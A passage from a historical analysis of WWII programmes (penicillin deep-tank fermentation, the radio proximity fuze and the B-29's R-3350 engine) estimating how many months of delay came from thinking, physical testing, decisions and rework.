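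They nevertheless began with shallow vessels, and by March 1942 they had made enough penicillin to treat one patient. At Pfizer, the engineer John McKeen set up a pilot plant in 1941, according to his memorial from the National Academies Press. The plant also used surface growth at first, and stray microbes ruined entire batches.

Kane proposed deep tanks instead. Flavell-While describes the objections in *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers*. New tanks were hard to get in wartime, so Pfizer would have to give up tanks that were profitably making citric acid and a vitamin. Nobody knew whether the drug would survive the journey to a battlefield, and a rival might find a cheaper method. The board eventually agreed and bought an old ice factory in Brooklyn.

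McKeen searched the surrounding states for second-hand boilers and other equipment. His men worked sixteen hours a day, seven days a week, and finished the plant in four months instead of the planned six. It had fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks, and within four months it was making five times as much penicillin as Pfizer had expected.

The plant's opening date matters because it shows how long Pfizer hesitated. Flavell-While gives 1 March 1943, and the American Chemical Society gives 1 March 1944. The later date fits the output figures much better, since American production stayed very small until late 1943. If the plant opened on that date after a four-month conversion, work began around the start of November 1943. But Flavell-While says Pfizer bought the ice factory in early 1943. If that is also right, either Pfizer waited several months before starting the conversion, or the conversion took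 much longer than four months.

The War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, took charge of expanding output in 1943. It considered more than 175 companies, chose 21 and gave them top priority for equipment. Some of them had chosen the wrong process. Costello writes that Lederle entered the market with surface growth and that competition had forced it out by 1947.

Australia shows how quickly others could start once they had seen the American methods. Staff from a government laboratory in Melbourne toured the American companies in September 1943, and by March 1944, about six months later, the laboratory was supplying penicillin for army trials. Its output was much smaller than Pfizer's.

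### The attempt to make penicillin without a mould

Many chemists expected to replace the mould. If they could work out the structure of the penicillin molecule, they might make it from ordinary chemicals. Swann (2009), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, notes that almost all histories of the drug neglect this effort.

Short gives several reasons for pursuing synthesis alongside fermentation. Fermented penicillin was impure, yields were low, and even in April 1944 a pound of pure penicillin cost about $45,000 to make. Biochemists in both countries also thought they could synthesize it within a practical time. Merck had seen synthetic vitamin B make extraction from natural sources obsolete, and it expected the same to happen with penicillin. Pursuing both methods was a hedge, like building rival enrichment plants at Oak Ridge.

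At least ten laboratories worked on the problem. Nine companies, including Merck, Pfizer, Squibb and Lilly, signed research contracts with the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development, and Oxford's chemists also took part. The companies paid for the research themselves, and Costello suggests they did so to strengthen their claim to any patents.

In late 1943 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain at Oxford proposed that the penicillin molecule contained a beta-lactam, a ring of four atoms. Chemists at Merck could not confirm it. The American and British moulds made slightly different penicillins, which added to the confusion. By January 1945, X-ray studies at Oxford, in which Dorothy Hodgkin took a leading part, had shown that Abraham and Chain were right.

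Knowing penicillin's structure did not give the chemists a way to synthesize it. Its beta-lactam ring is very unstable, so they needed reactions gentle enough to close the ring without destroying it. By December 1945 nobody had a commercially practical process for synthesizing penicillin, and the American government withdrew its support. John Sheehan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology achieved the first complete synthesis in 1957, twelve years after the X-ray results.

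Costello blames the pursuit of synthesis for part of the delay in fermentation. Companies put their research into synthesis because they could hope to patent a synthetic process, whereas the government held the key patents on deep tanks. In this view, rapid progress came once the government settled the patent terms in early 1944. The timing makes this doubtful, because Pfizer's plant was only three weeks from opening when officials read the terms to the manufacturers on 8 February 1944. Pfizer had also signed a synthesis contract, which evidently did not stop it from building tanks. Other companies may still have been slower to invest in equipment that a synthetic process could have made worthless.

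### Would better thinking have made synthesis faster?

There is a reasonable case that better chemists would have synthesised penicillin sooner. The right structure was on paper in late 1943, more than a year before everyone accepted it. Realising earlier that two different penicillins were causing the conflict could have ended the argument and left more time for the synthesis. Chemical trials can also be much shorter than the ten days needed for a batch of mould. Choosing a sequence of reactions is largely reasoning, and much better chemists might have found one in two years instead of the twelve it took.

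The case against is stronger, mainly because of the timetable. Even if a synthetic plant had taken only as long to build as Pfizer's conversion, it would have needed a workable process by about the end of 1943 to match fermentation's output in May 1944. Abraham and Chain first proposed the structure of penicillin at about that time. Chemists would have had to identify the molecule, invent gentle reactions and turn them into an industrial process in the time it actually took just to identify the molecule.

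They also needed penicillin to study, and in 1942 there was hardly any, so even synthesis required better fermentation first. Once companies had improved the moulds, synthetic penicillin would also have had to compete with fermented penicillin, whose price fell from $20 per 100,000 units in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949. According to MIT Technology Review, manufacturers still use descendants of the cantaloupe mould.

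Much more capable chemists might well have synthesised penicillin before 1957, but they are very unlikely to have done so in time to supply the Normandy landings.

### The delays in months

The table uses the same method as the earlier ones, with bulk supply in May 1944 as the end date. It leaves out the ordinary time needed to build a factory.

| Delay | Category | Time lost in the programme (months) | Time lost to bulk supply (months) |
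|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the broth and the tank process | Thinking | 2–4 | 1–3 |
| Growing, screening and improving moulds | Physical | 6–12 | 4–8 |
| Trials on patients while the drug was scarce | Physical | 6–12 | 0–3 |
| Finding equipment in wartime | Physical | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| Getting companies to take part in 1941 | Decision | 3–5 | 1–3 |
| Committing to deep-tank plants | Decision | 6–12 | 3–8 |
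| Lost batches, foaming and purification losses | Rework | 2–4 | 1–2 |

The last column contains 5 to 13 months of physical delay, 4 to 11 of decision delay, 1 to 3 of thinking and 1 to 2 of rework. The low figures add up to 11 months and the high ones to 29. The high figures cannot all be right, because the total penalty was only 16 to 19 months and several delays overlapped. For example, researchers went on improving moulds while Pfizer's managers argued about tanks.

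The delay in committing to deep tanks is the hardest to judge. The method was known in December 1941, so a bolder company might have started building in 1942. But the early strains were poor, and a large plant built around them might have produced little until better moulds arrived. The low figure assumes that the companies were mostly waiting for those moulds, and the high figure assumes that they were mostly hesitating. Germany's experience suggests that hesitation did not always end. German chemists began work on penicillin in 1942 but had only very limited amounts of the injectable drug by October 1944, partly because German medicine was committed to an older family of drugs, the sulphonamides.

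Instant thinking alone would have saved one to three of the 34 months, or 3 to 9 per cent. If better-planned experiments had also halved the time spent on growing and screening moulds, the saving would have been three to seven months, or 9 to 21 per cent.

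## The proximity fuze, 1940 to 1943

The proximity fuze engineers eventually needed only two days to examine a batch of fuzes, order a change from the factory and fire the new version from a gun, while the penicillin researchers waited about ten days for each batch of mould to grow in shallow vessels. The engineers could also fire hundreds of shells in a day.

A fuze is the part of a shell that sets off the explosive. Anti-aircraft gunners had mostly used time fuzes, which the crew set before firing to go off after a chosen number of seconds. A shell moving at 2,000 feet per second covers 100 feet in a twentieth of a second, so a tiny timing error could make it explode too far from the aircraft to damage it. The proximity fuze needed no setting because it contained a small radio that set off the shell within about 70 feet of an aircraft.

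### An old idea and fragile parts

*VT Fuzes* (Rowland and Boyd, 1953), a chapter in the Navy's official history of its ordnance bureau, describes how the fuze worked. The fuze's radio sent out a steady wave, and an aircraft reflected some of it back. Because the shell and the aircraft were moving relative to each other, the returning wave had a slightly different frequency, and the two waves combined into a low-frequency ripple. The ripple grew stronger as the shell came closer, until it triggered a vacuum tube that acted as a switch, and a stored electric charge fired the detonator.

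In a 1945 statement that appears in the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, the laboratory in charge of the fuze acknowledged that people in several countries had suggested the principle long before 1940. Inventors had patented many versions without explaining how to manufacture them. British scientists had been working on fuzes for rockets and bombs since at least 1939, and they gave the Americans their circuits.

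The hard part was building a radio that could survive being fired from a gun. Firing subjected every component to about 20,000 times the force of gravity, and the shell then spun nearly 500 times a second. The glass vacuum tubes and the battery had to withstand this and fit in a space about the size of a pint milk bottle. The British thought nobody could make such a fuze during the war.

### From the request to the first shipment

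| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 August 1940 | The Navy asks a committee of civilian scientists for a proximity fuze |
| Spring 1941 | The developers concentrate on the radio type |
| Late April 1941 | A transmitter fired from a gun works throughout its flight |
| September 1941 | A complete fuze works at the end of its flight |
| 29 January 1942 | 52 per cent of a batch work, and pilot production follows |
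| April 1942 | First firings at a real aircraft, hung from a balloon |
| Mid-1942 | A satisfactory safety clock is ready |
| 12 August 1942 | Trials begin aboard the cruiser Cleveland |
| September 1942 | Full-scale production begins |
| Mid-November 1942 | The first 5,000 shells are ready to go overseas |
| 5 January 1943 | The cruiser Helena shoots down a Japanese bomber |

These dates come from Rowland and Boyd and from N. E. Dilley's 1950 technical history, which the Naval Historical Center reprints. Dilley was one of the laboratory's scientists.

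Within two weeks of the Navy's request, the committee had created a group called Section T under the physicist Merle Tuve. A day of crude tests made the project look possible. According to the memoir *Richard Brooke Roberts*, Tuve asked his colleague Roberts one afternoon whether a glass tube could withstand the force of firing. That evening an old radio tube survived 8,000 times the force of gravity. The next morning a smaller one, attached to a lead sphere, survived 20,000 when Roberts dropped it from the top of a laboratory building.

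Tuve split the work into small problems and gave each to a different person or team. Several teams studied fuzes triggered by light, sound or static electricity, while others worked on tougher tubes and batteries.

By September 1941 the main problem was shells exploding too early. The shock of firing made the tubes vibrate, and the amplifier responded to the resulting electrical noise as it would to a target. The engineers traced much of the problem to a tube with two heated filaments, whose vibrations combined to make noise at the frequencies the amplifier picked up. They replaced it with a single-filament tube.

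Tuve's other great worry was whether the fuze would fire at the right moment. A moving shell throws its fragments forward and outward in a cone, and the aircraft has to be inside that cone. Researchers at the University of Michigan studied the question with small models. The firings in April 1942 at Parris Island, a Marine base, suggested that the shells were bursting in about the right place.

The Cleveland trials used radio-controlled planes as targets. Howeth, who was aboard, wrote in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) that the guns destroyed all three available planes on the first day with four bursts. Henry Porter, who ran many of Section T's firing tests, remembered the last plane falling the next morning. His *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes* puts the total at fewer than a dozen fuzes.

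The first shipment marks the finish better than the Helena's success, whose timing depended on when an enemy appeared. The shipment was also large enough to be useful, since the fleet fired only about 9,100 of these 5-inch shells in all of 1943. It was ready 27 months after the Navy's request. Subtracting the Liberty ship's 15 to 18 months leaves a novelty penalty of 9 to 12 months. The true penalty may be larger, because a familiar type of fuze would not have needed new shipyards.

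### Shooting straight up

The best way to test a part was to fire it and get it back. Tuve's staff made a gun from steel tubing and took it to a friend's farm near Vienna, Virginia. In the interview *Merle Tuve* (Christman 1967), Tuve recalled that they fired straight up, which he thought was very unlikely to hit anyone, then listened for the thump in the pasture and dug up the shell.

Engineers could see what had broken in a recovered shell, but the damage could have come from either firing or landing. Porter's group solved this by placing steel balls over a strip of lead. The balls dented one place on the strip at firing and another at landing, so the engineers could compare the two shocks. They also set the components in clear plastic to see what had moved. In later tests, a puff of smoke showed whether and when the fuze had worked.

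Porter describes firing batches of 5 or 20 shells to try out a change, and batches of 20 to 100 to measure how often a design worked. At the height of the programme his crews often fired and recovered more than 600 shells a day. Their record was 785 in one day, of which they recovered 770. At their last test field they could fire into two areas while diggers cleared two others.

The larger lots were necessary because a small one gives only a rough success rate. For a fuze that works with probability *p*, the typical error in a lot of *n* shells is

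√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

When half the fuzes work, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 11 percentage points for a test of 20 shells and 5 points for 100. A test of 20 shells could reveal a fault that ruined most of the fuzes, but it could not reliably distinguish a design that worked 50 per cent of the time from one that worked 60 per cent of the time.

Once the Crosley Corporation had a production line, a full round of testing took two days. In that time the engineers examined the recovered fuzes, decided on a change and telephoned the factory. Crosley's staff adjusted the line, made a new lot and sent it to Washington by rail, where workers put the fuzes into shells and trucked them to the field.

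This physical delay differed from the wait at Hanford, where nobody could do much to speed up the production of plutonium. The fuze engineers faced many short waits, and they could learn more from each one by firing several designs together. Extra guns would not have shortened the two days, because most of that time probably went into making and moving the fuzes.

Calculation still replaced some tests. Raymond Mindlin, a stress engineer from Columbia University, worked out graphs showing how much force the fine wire structures inside a tube could withstand, depending on their shape and material. Porter thought this largely solved the problem of designing the structures. Without the graphs, the engineers would have had to fire many more weak shapes to find the strong ones.

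The tests could also mislead. When engineers adapted the fuze for British guns, they tested its safety device at higher spins than the shells reached, so they did not discover that it failed at lower ones. Air friction in flight also melted solder in the British fuze, and the same fault appeared in a new American model in August 1944. Dilley writes that the engineers had not fully understood the cause the first time. A better understanding of the first failure might have prevented the second, but faster testing would not have.

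### Accepting a fuze that worked half the time

The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office that bought ammunition, required only half the fuzes to work. Rowland and Boyd call this ridiculously low by the Bureau's normal standards, but even a fuze that failed half the time would be far better than a time fuze. Tuve told his staff that he wanted them to save time, not money. Porter recalled a naval officer's estimate that the delay meant losing the equivalent of a cruiser every month and 150 lives a day.

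The 1943 results support the low standard. Proximity fuzes made up a quarter of the 5-inch anti-aircraft shells fired that year but accounted for 51 per cent of the aircraft shot down. Shell for shell, they were about three times as effective:

(51/25) ÷ (49/75) ≈ 3.1.

If about 70 per cent of proximity fuzes worked, as in a mid-1942 test of factory-made ones, a version that worked half the time would still have been about twice as good as a time fuze. Waiting for the better version would have left ships with time fuzes until it was ready.

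In the test of 29 January 1942, 52 per cent of the fuzes went off near the water at the end of a five-mile flight. Tests of this kind are uncertain, so the result did not firmly prove that the design had passed. The Bureau still told Crosley to begin pilot production at once.

### The cost of starting early

The Bureau committed more than $50 million before anyone had fired a proximity fuze at a real target. The design kept changing after that, so factories ran pilot lines beside their main assembly lines, and government scientists often argued with company engineers. The price fell from $732 for an experimental fuze to $18 by 1945, by which time the Navy had bought about 22 million fuzes for a little over $1 billion.

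The tubes caused the most waste. The president of Raytheon, one of the manufacturers, warned Tuve that his company normally threw away the first $100,000 to $200,000 worth of any new tube while its workers learned to make it. Tuve also paid several companies to develop tubes at the same time. In a 1944 letter that *APL and the VT Fuze* (1962) reproduces, he explained that all five of the first designs were tough enough to be fired from the gun, but most were hard to mass-produce. One company never got beyond laboratory quantities after two years. Another made two million tubes of such poor quality that the programme set them aside. Of the five, only Sylvania made good tubes in enormous numbers.

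Each fuze used five tubes, so the two million rejects could have supplied 400,000 fuzes. Sylvania's price fell from $5.50 a tube to less than 40 cents. At those prices, the rejects would have cost between about $0.8 million and $11 million, at most about 1 per cent of the programme's spending on fuzes. As with the rival plants at Oak Ridge, it was better to pay for several attempts than to wait to learn which one would succeed.

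Early shipment also meant accepting a dry battery that lasted as little as three months in the South Pacific. Engineers had a longer-lasting battery ready for experiments in February 1942. The shock of firing broke a glass container and released the liquid that made this battery work. It was not ready for the Navy's 5-inch fuze until about May 1944, so waiting for it would have kept the fuze out of service for another 18 months.

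### What firing could not prove

A shell that exploded just outside the gun could kill its own crew. *APL and the VT Fuze* gives the safety standard as no more than one such burst in a million shells. Even with cheap tests, the engineers could not confirm this by firing. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing no bursts in *n* firings would be about

e^(−*n*/1,000,000).

That chance falls to 5 per cent only after about three million firings, which would have taken nearly 14 years at 600 shells a day.

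The engineers therefore had to rely on careful design and inspection. They fitted a small clock that kept the fuze from working for the first 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after firing. They largely adapted it from the mechanism in an existing time fuze, but did not have a satisfactory version until the middle of 1942, several months after the radio had met the 50 per cent standard. Dilley calls the clock the last essential component, so it may have held up the trials at sea. Porter wrote that nobody traced a premature detonation or similar accident to the fuzes in service.

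### How much of a test round was thinking

Porter does not record how long the engineers spent examining failures and choosing a change. If they spent half a day of each two-day test round, thinking would be 25 per cent of the round, and doing it instantly would make each round 1.3 times as fast. The same half-day added to ten days of growing mould would be less than 5 per cent of the total, so removing it would save little time.

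If thinking took 25 per cent of the 24 months from the Navy's request to the Cleveland trials, it took six months, which is probably the most it could have delayed the fuze. In 1941 the companies were still making tubes by hand, so a test round took longer and thinking was a smaller part of it. The engineers could also study one lot while their colleagues fired another. If that happened often, thinking may have delayed the fuze by only about two months.

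Cheap tests also made some thinking less valuable. An engineer who could fire 20 shells cheaply had less need to predict exactly how a tube would fail. The designers of a bomber like the B-29, whose full-scale tests were slow and expensive, had much more reason to get their predictions right.

### The delays in months

The table uses the same method as the earlier ones, with the first shipment in November 1942 as the finishing date.

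| Delay | Category | Time lost in the programme (months) | Time lost to the first shipment (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out tougher tubes and quieter circuits | Thinking | 4–6 | 2–5 |
| Designing the safety clock | Thinking | 1–3 | 0–1 |
| Making, firing and recovering test fuzes | Physical | 6–9 | 3–5 |
| Preparing factories for tubes and fuzes | Physical | 2–4 | 1–2 |
| Comparing types of fuze before choosing radio | Decision | 3–6 | 0–1 |
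| Faults in early production | Rework | 1–2 | 0–1 |

The last column lists 4 to 7 months of physical delay, 2 to 6 months of thinking, and up to one month each of decision delay and rework. The high figures add up to 15 months, more than the whole penalty, because work on the tubes, the clock and the factories overlapped.

Decisions caused little delay. The comparison of fuze types lasted until the spring of 1941, but Section T was already working on the tubes that the radio version needed. Tuve's staff could also act without asking many people. Allard's *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze* quotes one of them recalling that the people in charge of technical work also had the authority to spend money.

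Instant thinking alone would have saved two to six of the 27 months, or 7 to 22 per cent. If better planning had also halved the time spent on test firings, the saving would have been about three and a half to eight and a half months, or 13 to 31 per cent. The higher saving would have required the engineers to predict half of what they learned from the recovered shells, which is doubtful for faults such as brittle glass or a poor weld.

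## The B-29 bomber and its engine, 1940 to 1944

The fuze engineers could fire 600 shells in a day, but the first B-29 prototype made only 22 flights in its first fourteen weeks. Each flight needed four working engines and put a crew at risk. Engineers found faults slowly, and the Army had already ordered 1,664 bombers by the day of the first flight.

The Army wanted a bomber that could fly higher and farther than any it had. Planners in 1944 estimated that the B-29 could fly 3,500 miles with four tons of bombs. Its pressurised cabin kept the air breathable at great height. Gunners inside the cabin aimed most of the guns by remote control, using a simple computer. Two earlier giant prototypes, the XB-15 and XB-19, had failed largely because they lacked power. The B-29 relied on a new engine, the Wright R-3350, which produced 2,200 horsepower.

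### From the request to the first raid

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 January 1940 | The Air Corps, the Army's air service, asks manufacturers for designs |
| 6 September 1940 | It orders two prototypes from Boeing, later three |
| 17 May 1941 | It authorises Boeing to start production when ready |
| June 1941 | Work begins on a new plant in Wichita, Kansas |
| 21 September 1942 | First flight |
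| 18 February 1943 | The second prototype crashes |
| June 1943 | The third prototype makes eight flights |
| July 1943 | The first production bomber leaves the line |
| January 1944 | 16 of the 97 bombers built are serviceable |
| 15 April 1944 | 150 bombers are ready for combat |
| 5 June 1944 | First combat mission, against Bangkok |
| 15 June 1944 | First raid on Japan |

Most of the dates up to July 1943 come from the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. It puts the production order six months before the first flight, but the dates it gives for the two events are 16 months apart. The plant's starting date and the April figure come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29's Battle of Kansas* (2012).

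The B-29 programme took about 50 months from the request for designs to produce a force of 150 bombers ready for combat, which is a reasonable measure of useful output. A proven bomber from a similar new plant might have taken 24 to 30 months, which makes the novelty penalty 20 to 26 months. Using the Liberty ship's 15 to 18 months as the baseline would overstate the penalty, at 32 to 35 months, because a bomber factory is harder to set up than a shipyard. The Wichita plant took 18 months to complete, and many of its workers had never touched an aeroplane.

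In 1941 the air planners meant to send most of their B-29s against Germany. By the spring of 1943 they could see that, because of the delay, the first groups would arrive too late to do much before the invasion of France, so they decided to use them against Japan instead.

### An engine with little flying behind it

Wright Aeronautical began work on the R-3350 in 1936 and first ran it in 1937. The engine was air-cooled, with 18 cylinders in two rings of nine around the crankshaft. Wright was busy mass-producing smaller engines and gave this one little attention. McCutcheon, in *Wright R-3350 "Cyclone 18"*, adds that a complicated 42-cylinder engine, which Wright eventually abandoned, also took engineers away from the R-3350.

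Before the B-29 order, Wright had delivered only seven R-3350s to the Army, all for the XB-19. That aircraft first flew in 1941, but it used its engines only at low power and low altitude. According to HistoryNet, Wright built about two dozen working R-3350s between 1937 and 1942, and all had serious trouble with their cooling, exhaust valves and reduction gear, which lets the propeller turn more slowly than the engine. (McCutcheon counts 65 engines shipped for flight tests by September 1942, so two dozen may be too low.)

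The engineers knew of several faults before the bomber flew. McCutcheon (2024), in *U.S. Military Aircraft Engine Development, 1935–1947*, a chronology drawn from Army records, reports that one version of the engine finished a 150-hour test in August 1942, but its reduction gear was unsatisfactory. Wright and the Army still judged the engine safe to fly for at least 100 hours in test aircraft.

The first prototype went through 17 engines to log 99½ hours. These are almost certainly engine hours, because the four aircraft then testing the R-3350 logged only 365 engine hours between them. On a four-engined bomber, 99½ engine hours is about 25 hours in the air, or a little over an hour per flight. Each engine averaged about six hours.

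More ground testing would not necessarily have helped. By January 1943 Wright had run one version of the engine for about 5,700 hours on test stands, but the reduction gears failed in long climbs, when the engine worked hard and oil pressure at the front was low. A test stand could not easily reproduce those conditions.

### Why it overheated and caught fire

The R-3350 was air-cooled, and according to NASA its cylinder heads had too little surface area to shed enough heat, so the exhaust valves overheated and failed. Its carburettor also spread fuel unevenly among the cylinders, which made some run hotter than others.

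The bomber made these faults worse. NASA's *Boeing B–29 Superfortress at the Aircraft Engine Research Laboratory* reports that the plane had to carry 20,000 pounds more armament than its designers had planned, which pushed the engines to their limits. The B-29 had little spare power or cooling, whereas the Hanford reactor had spare fuel channels when xenon appeared. Crews also closed the cowl flaps, the hinged panels that let hot air out of the engine housing, to fly in formation at high altitude.

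Hot weather reduced the margin further. For a given flow of air, the heat a cylinder loses is roughly

heat lost = *k* × (*T*cylinder − *T*air),

where *k* depends on the cylinder's surface and the airflow. Suppose the cylinder head can safely reach 250°C. The difference is 235 degrees on a 15°C day and 205 on a 45°C day, so the same airflow removes 13 per cent less heat. An engine that barely stayed cool in Seattle would overheat in India. In the spring of 1944, five B-29s on their way there crashed near Karachi in two days.

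Overheating often led to fire. King Air Magazine's *Wichita Builds the B-29* explains that the head of an overheated valve could break off its stem, and the debris often started a fire inside the engine. If the fire reached the engine's accessory section, the magnesium alloy there burned fiercely and could weaken or burn through the main spar, the beam that supports the wing.

The second prototype caught fire on 18 February 1943 and crashed into a factory in Seattle. It killed the test pilot Edmund Allen, ten engineers aboard and about 20 people on the ground. Ortensie says in *FLASHBACK*, an article by the Air Force Materiel Command's history office, that investigators found defective engines and unacceptable quality control at their manufacturer. McCutcheon says the investigators finally blamed Boeing's design of the fuel tank filler. Both accounts may be right, because the investigations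 examined the whole engine programme as well as this fire.

### How long the repairs took

The Army grounded every aircraft with the R-3350. Engineers analysed all the engine failures and proposed many changes, but the Army adopted only the most critical ones because it had to send bombers to China in the spring of 1944. The rest had to wait, even though engineers already knew they were needed.

| Fault | Known by | Repairs to finished bombers |
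|---|---|---|
| Reduction gear and its oil supply | August 1942 | Rebuilt engines in early 1944, about 19 months later |
| Exhaust valves | 1942 | Better valves in early 1944, with more changes after the crashes that spring |
| Cylinder cooling | Autumn 1942 | Partial improvements in early 1944, with more after tests that summer |

McCutcheon dates the rebuilt engines to the middle of 1944, but he also says mechanics fitted them outdoors in the Kansas winter, so the work must have started earlier.

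Engineers had some stopgaps within weeks. They added outside pipes to carry more oil to the front of the engine, and pilots learned to fly level after take-off to gain speed before climbing. Permanent changes took much longer because factories had to make new tools as well as new parts. Engine builders and their suppliers eventually made 48,500 engineering and tooling changes. One fault could require many of these changes, so there were far fewer separate faults.

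Some solutions needed parts that American factories could not yet supply. Wright wanted forged cylinder heads, which would have cooled better than cast ones, but the country lacked the forging capacity. Engineers also wanted to inject fuel straight into the cylinders, which would have prevented dangerous backfires, but manufacturers could not make the pumps accurately enough. They first had to develop a compromise with two pumps and an adapted carburettor.

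Laboratory work continued after the bombers had gone to war. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor, tested single cylinders and found that a slightly longer cylinder head stopped the valve failures. In the summer of 1944 it ran the R-3350 engine in a wind tunnel that imitated high altitude, then reshaped the housing to improve the airflow. It still had to flight-test the changes on a B-29, according to NASA. The engine ran for about 100 hours before it needed an overhaul when it entered service, and for 400 by the end of the war.

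### Building before the design was finished

The Air Corps normally tested an aircraft before buying it in quantity. It ordered 13 B-17s, Boeing's earlier heavy bomber, six months after the model's first successful flight, and the first of them arrived a year after the order. But it approved production of the B-29 based on blueprints and a wooden model, a decision that people in the programme called the three-billion-dollar gamble.

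By a rough calculation, ordering the B-29 before its first flight saved 8 to 12 months. The Air Corps ordered the bombers in May 1941, and 150 were ready 35 months later. Waiting for the first flight would have delayed the order by 16 months. If the extra design time had avoided all of the rework, which took four to eight months by the estimates below, the bombers would have been ready 27 to 31 months after the later order, between December 1944 and April 1945. The actual saving was probably larger, because many faults appeared only in flight and would have caused rework anyway.

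General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army's air forces, estimated that normal methods could not deliver the B-29 before 1945. According to the official history, the first B-29s left for overseas four years after the first designs, instead of the expected five.

The Air Corps also ordered prototypes of a rival bomber, the XB-32, as a backup, but these used the same engine. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Allison V-3420-9 Type Test* describes a better backup. In February 1941 the Air Corps asked the engine maker Allison for a substitute engine that could be fitted to the B-29 if the R-3350 was late. By August 1942 a version of that engine had passed a 150-hour test at 2,300 horsepower, though it had trouble at 2,600. But Allison was already overstretched, and a B-29 did not fly with the substitute until December 1944. Switching would also have meant preparing new engine factories.

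Early production made each correction harder. Workers in Wichita altered bombers on the line as faults appeared, but the other factories had trouble making the same changes. New bombers flew straight from the factory to modification centres, where mechanics brought them up to date. The proven B-17 also went through such centres, according to Vintage Aviation News' *Setting the Record Straight*, so the newness of the B-29's design explains only part of its rework.

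### The backlog in Kansas

By 1 October 1943 the Army's operational units had received only 21 B-29s. Ortensie reports that in January 1944 only 16 of the 97 bombers built were serviceable, which left 81 unfit to fly. McCutcheon says that 81 unfinished bombers received rebuilt engines, and these were probably the same aircraft.

Arnold visited Kansas on 9 March and asked how many bombers could leave for India the next day. The answer was none, according to *The Battle of Kansas* (1945), an article in the Kansas Historical Quarterly. Arnold put the B-29 ahead of every other air force programme and ordered suppliers to finish its parts first. Boeing sent 600 workers, and the Army brought in mechanics from other bases. They had 150 bombers ready by 15 April, 37 days after his visit, an average of about four a day.

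Hangars were scarce, so most of the work took place outdoors, in temperatures as low as −19°C. On the coldest days people could work for only 20 minutes before they had to warm up. They replaced engines and whole rudders, strengthened the structure with steel plates, and resoldered thousands of electrical connections.

Only some of this work corrected the design. The faults in the electrical joints came mostly from bad workmanship, and some bombers had left the factory without engines because none were available. King Air Magazine adds that workers had made thousands of parts by hand because their tools had not arrived, and some bombers weighed hundreds of pounds more than others. The first 100 bombers from Wichita took an average of 157,000 hours of labour each, but by the end of the war each took fewer than 20,000. A proven bomber built in the same new plant would have had many of the same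 problems, although its drawings would have changed less often.

Poor management also caused part of the backlog. Arnold described the programme as "void of organization, management, and leadership", and staff could not say where missing parts were. He had seen the production line in January, and the order he gave in March required no new knowledge, so he might have given it two months earlier. The gain would have been smaller if the improved engines were not ready by then.

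The bombers were still unreliable when they left. The engines and their systems directly caused 14 of the 29 crashes by May 1944. On 15 June, 68 B-29s took off to bomb a steelworks in Japan and 47 reached it. The Army lost seven aircraft, most of them to accidents and mechanical failures. Like the Navy with the fuze, the Army had accepted an imperfect weapon, but a B-29 engine failure could kill a whole crew.

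### Which faults calculation could have caught

Better calculation could have caught the vibration. With nine cylinders in each ring, the uneven motion of the pistons made the engine wobble and bent the propeller shaft until it broke. An engineer could have worked out this wobble in 1936 from the geometry of the moving parts and added the balancing weights that later cured it. Designers could also have estimated the pressure loss in the narrow oil passages and how much harder the engines would have to work as the bomber grew heavier.

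Careful review might have caught two of the fire hazards. Engineers knew that magnesium burns, so they could have asked what would happen if a fire reached the accessories near the spar. Someone could also have questioned the position or shape of the fuel filler before the prototype flew.

Engineers had to measure cooling because nobody could accurately calculate how much heat would pass from a hot cylinder into turbulent air. But they could study the valves with a single cylinder on a test stand. Wright could have run such tests at high power years earlier, and the Air Corps could have flown the XB-19 harder in 1941. With better planning, either step would have revealed the fault sooner using existing equipment.

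Other faults would have appeared only in running engines and finished aircraft. The uneven flow of fuel to 18 cylinders was too complicated to calculate in the 1940s. Some valves failed because of manufacturing flaws in the metal, and others because the rings they rested on came loose. Army engineers linked the loose rings to faulty materials and to pressure on the contractor to deliver quickly. A perfect design would not have prevented the flawed metal or the loose rings.

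Finding a fault early mattered as much as finding it at all. If engineers had designed a better cylinder head in 1940, the factories could have built their tools to suit it. By 1943, the same change meant replacing tools that suppliers had just installed, and the Army had to choose between delaying the engine and accepting a less safe one.

### The delays in months

The table uses the same method as the earlier ones and takes April 1944, when 150 bombers were combat-ready, as the finishing date. It leaves out the time that even a proven bomber would have needed for a new plant and new workers.

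| Delay | Category | Time lost in the programme (months) | Time lost to 150 ready bombers (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the aircraft and engine | Thinking | 10–14 | 4–8 |
| Building and testing prototypes and engines | Physical | 10–16 | 6–10 |
| Extra shortages of tools, skills and parts | Physical | 3–8 | 1–3 |
| Neglecting the engine before the first flight | Decision | 6–18 | 2–6 |
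| Giving the Kansas work priority late | Decision | 1–2 | 0–2 |
| Changes after the crash of February 1943 | Rework | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| Refitting finished bombers | Rework | 3–5 | 2–4 |

The last column contains 7 to 13 months of physical delay, 4 to 8 of thinking, 4 to 8 of rework and 2 to 8 of decision delay. These add up to between 17 and 37 months, a range that includes the penalty of 20 to 26 months. The high figures overlap because engineers tested and redesigned the engine while workers built the bombers.

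The estimate for thinking is much lower than the time design took. Boeing spent many of the 32 months before the first flight on drawings, but its workers were building prototypes for part of that time, and the engine finished its 150-hour test only a month before the flight. Even if Boeing had designed the airframe instantly, it would still have needed engines. The Wichita plant could not have started full production before 1943 unless the Air Corps had ordered it sooner.

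Instant thinking alone would have saved four to eight of the 50 months, or 8 to 16 per cent. If better analysis had also prevented half of the rework, the saving would have been 6 to 12 months, or 12 to 24 per cent. The larger saving would have required engineers to find the faults before the factories installed their tools, and the Army to let them delay production to make the changes.

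## What the six programmes have in common and where they differ

The B-29 took about 50 months to become useful and the proximity fuze took 27, yet both lost a similar share of that time to thinking. The other four programmes lost a smaller share. The table compares all six, in months. The figures are estimates derived from the case histories above, not published measurements.

| Programme and useful output | Total time | Novelty penalty | Thinking | Testing, materials and construction | Rework | Decisions |
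|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium for the first bomb | 31 | 13–16 | 0–3 | 9–15 | 1–3.5 | 0.5–2 |
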